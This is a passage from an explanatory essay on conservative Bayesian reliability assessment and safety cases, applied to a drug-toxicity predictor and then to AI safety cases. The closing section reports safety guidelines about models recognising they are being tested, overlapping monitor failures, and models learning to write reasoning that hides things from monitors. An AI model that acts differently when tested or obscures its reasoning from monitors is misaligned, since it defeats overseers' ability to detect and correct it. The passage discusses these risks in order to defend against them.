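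Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But they point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is right. The company's system therefore doesn't qualify for questions about a compound's toxicity, because a computer could ask it millions of them overnight but checking an answer can take months of laboratory work.

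Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They found that combining tests with evidence about a system's structure and how engineers built it supports stronger claims than tests alone, but not a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours. The combination may be enough for a target like the drug company's, which is to keep a participant's chance of liver failure below one in 10,000.

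### The worst case after a clean record

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) helped to develop it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They start from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so experts will have to keep using their judgement.

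An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An expert who has studied a design can seldom provide one, but she may be able to give a single number, θ, for her confidence that the system never fails. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method that considers every prior consistent with that number and reports the worst result.

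Let p be the system's chance of failing on any one use. The expert gives probability θ to p being zero. The other 1 − θ covers systems that can fail, and she does not say how often they do. A system with failure chance p passes n checks and then fails on the next use with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ × p.

If p is large, the system would probably have failed a check. If p is tiny, it probably won't fail on the next use either. The product is greatest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(e × (n + 1)), with e ≈ 2.718. So the probability of n clean checks followed by a failure is at most about (1 − θ)/(e × (n + 1)). The probability of n clean checks is at least θ, because a system that never fails passes them all. Dividing one by the other gives

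chance of failure on the next use ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × e × (n + 1)), approximately.

With θ = 0.9 and 3,000 clean checks, this is

0.1 / (0.9 × 2.718 × 3,001) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000.

| Confidence that the system never fails | Worst case with no checks | Worst case after 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1.2 in a million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1.2 in 10,000 |

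The formula is slightly too pessimistic because it leaves out the flawed systems that would also pass every check. The exact worst case is about 1.3 in 100,000 for θ = 0.9 and 9 in 100,000 for θ = 0.5.

An expert with 90% confidence in the design argument and no checks must allow for a 10% chance that the system always fails. Passing the checks makes frequent failure very unlikely, so the remaining doubt is mainly about failures too rare to have shown up. Without the design argument (θ = 0), however, the method gives no useful limit, because a sufficiently pessimistic expert can still believe that the system nearly always fails and attribute 3,000 passes to luck.

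These figures are for the next use only. Salako and Muhammad give the worst case for any number of future uses. With θ = 0.9 and 3,000 clean checks, the chance of at least one failure is up to about 2.6% over the next 3,000 uses and 9.8% over the next million. The second figure is nearly all of the expert's initial 10% doubt, because a fault rare enough to go undetected in 3,000 checks can easily cause a failure in a million uses. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the safety case for a long deployment depends almost entirely on the design argument.

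### When the checks count in full

The calculation assumes that the company samples its checks from the same distribution as real uses, that the results are independent, and that somebody knows the right answers. Forecasts of harm and new scientific theories fail to meet these assumptions in different ways.

An operator can sample the Guardrail's forecasts from real use, so the first assumption may hold for those forecasts, but a single outcome can't show whether a 2% forecast was right. The company could instead count a failure whenever the system clears a compound that proves deadly. But even an honest system will sometimes clear a deadly compound, so nobody should have much confidence that it will never do so.

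A weaker prior claim avoids this problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the system wrongly clears fewer than one compound in 100,000. After 3,000 clean checks, the worst-case probability that it wrongly clears the next compound is about 2.4 in 100,000, which is the one in 100,000 that the claim allows plus the earlier figure of 1.4 in 100,000.

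Experiments can supply correct answers for checking new theories, but only slowly, and the results already on record are for older compounds. Those results also may not be independent, because compounds of the same class often act on the same enzyme. Suppose the 3,000 checks cover 100 classes, and the 30 compounds in each class always pass or fail together. The company then effectively has only 100 independent checks, and with θ = 0.9 the worst case rises 30-fold, to about 4 in 10,000.

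Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives limits for a sceptical assessor. She states how confident she is that the tests are independent, or that one result makes a similar one more or less likely, and the method again assumes the worst case. This is better than assuming independence, but someone still has to justify her confidence figures.

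### Where prior confidence could come from

The method fits the model-based case well, because a valid certificate from a true model does mean that the certified failure never happens. Suppose the painkiller's certificate depends on a core of 400 statements, and after their audit the experts are 99.9% sure of each. If any errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are true is

0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

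Now suppose 3,000 patients take the drug without liver failure. By the rule of three, that record alone supports a limit of only one in 1,000, and the audit alone leaves a 33% chance that something is wrong. Together they give

0.33 / (0.67 × 2.718 × 3,001) ≈ 6 in 100,000

for the next patient, which meets the company's target of one in 10,000. So neither the audit nor the trial has to be conclusive.

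The 67% assumes that the theory has left nothing out. If the experts think there is only an even chance of that, θ falls to about 34%, the limit rises to 2.4 in 10,000 and the drug misses the target. A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physics would justify a higher θ than one experts have only read. A black-box simulator comes with hardly any design argument, so its users have to rely mainly on tests.

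For a Predictor, θ would have to come largely from the safety theorem. Suppose somebody measured C_bad and R_shell and found that their product was one in a million. If an assessor thought there was an 80% chance that the theorem's assumptions held, her θ would still be only about 80%. Nobody can yet compute either factor, so θ is currently entirely a matter of judgement. θ also depends on how much extra risk the designers accept over a whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that a stricter limit on that risk usually makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which would lower θ.

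The theorem's θ concerns harm over a whole deployment, so the company can't simply combine it with 3,000 marked answers. To use the formula, the company would have to count whole deployments. If each deployment lasted a year and θ were 80%, three harmless years would lower the worst-case probability of harm in a fourth from 20% to about 2%, provided the fourth year resembled the others. But somebody would have to accept the first year's risk based on the design argument alone.

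### A flaw that spoils both

The formula can also mislead if one mistake makes the design argument wrong and the checks blind to it.

Suppose the theory wrongly implies that the body clears every poisonous product of the painkiller within days. Because of this error, the verifier certifies the dose and the company follows trial participants for only a month. If the damage takes two years to appear, the dose will pass the check even with 3,000 participants. A similar problem could arise with a Predictor if the program that prepares its data records manufacturers' claims as facts. The Predictor would then be wrong about some compounds, and an examiner who took the right answers from the same records would mark those errors correct.

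To see how much this matters, suppose an expert is 90% sure that the system never fails. She divides her doubt into 9% for flaws that the checks could reveal and 1% for flaws that they could not. Clean checks steadily reduce the 9%, but after any number of them the 1% is still there, and has even grown slightly:

0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%.

If a hidden flaw made the system fail once in 100 uses, it would add about 1.1 in 10,000 to the chance of failure on the next use. That is eight times the limit the formula gave for 3,000 clean checks.

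Butler and Finelli found a related problem in aircraft software. Engineers hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The calculated rates hold only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm this at such low failure rates. *Reasoning about the Reliability* analyses systems with two channels, one of which may be perfect, and finds that the assessor's beliefs about the two channels can also be dependent. The drug company has the same problem if one group of toxicologists both judges the theory and decides what the trial should measure.

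Adding a different kind of check is often better than adding more of the same kind. For example, following 200 participants for three years could reveal damage that would not appear in any of 3,000 one-month records.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason why a safety argument might fail. It might contradict the claim, as when a patient on the certified dose develops liver failure. It might cast doubt on the evidence, as when the laboratory's equipment was faulty. Or it might cast doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, as when a sound trial excluded heavy drinkers but the claim covers them. The company can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, narrow its claim, or openly accept the doubt and allow for it in θ.

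For each defeater, it helps to ask whether the planned checks would reveal the problem.

| Defeater | Would the planned checks reveal it? | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A second enzyme makes more of the known reactive product | Yes, if the trial measures that product | The small-dose study in volunteers |
| The damage appears after two years | No, if follow-up lasts a month | Longer follow-up |
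| The data program filed claims as facts | No, if the answer key uses the same records | New laboratory measurements |
| Developers chose training methods for the effects of earlier Predictors' answers | Probably not | Records of the developers' decisions |

A problem that the planned checks would miss belongs in the expert's 1%, which no quantity of clean results can reduce.

A failed check can be much stronger evidence than a clean one. If the claim was that the system never fails, one confirmed failure refutes it and the limit no longer holds. A weaker claim can survive a failure. Suppose the company gives a 90% chance that the system errs once in 100,000 decisions and a 10% chance that it errs once in 1,000. If 3,000 checks find no failures, the probability of the lower error rate rises from 90% to 99.4%. If they find one failure, it falls to 64%, and if they find two, it falls to about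 2%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates a different worst case for consecutive failures than for scattered ones, because a cluster suggests a common cause.

If the company repairs the one statement that failed, it should start counting again, because the other 2,999 checks were of the old system. It can keep those checks only if it can show that the repair changed nothing else. It may also find that the failed check itself was at fault, for example because a technician mislabelled a sample. But people who want to release a drug will easily find such explanations, so the company should decide in advance which ones it will accept.

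### Safety cases for today's AI systems

AI developers have only recently begun to write safety cases, and it is still unclear how well the methods of older industries apply to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find significant limitations in the alignment safety cases that borrow from those industries. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking developers to argue for safety can encourage them to defend a conclusion instead of assessing the risk. In the same article, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. His example is a problem too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, as in the formula's worst case.

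In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

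Several of OpenAI's guidelines deal with defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress, to guard against tests that no longer resemble real use. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents did, so that investigators can trust the evidence after an incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, each with the power to stop the run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, so that an alarm counts as a reason for doubt until somebody has answered it.

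The guidelines cover training but not deployment. LawZero's design rules out the kind of training they cover when the rewards depend on what happens after an answer. A Scientist AI would need its own list of defeaters, but many of the rules about records, reviewers and alarms would apply to it unchanged.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. How much the layers add depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, they jointly miss one in 10,000 when their misses are unrelated, but as many as one in 100 when their misses overlap. In one of the September guidelines, OpenAI addresses a shared cause of failure by recommending that the automated graders that reward a model in training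 not see its written reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that earns high scores, and monitors that later read its reasoning would miss what it had learned to leave out.
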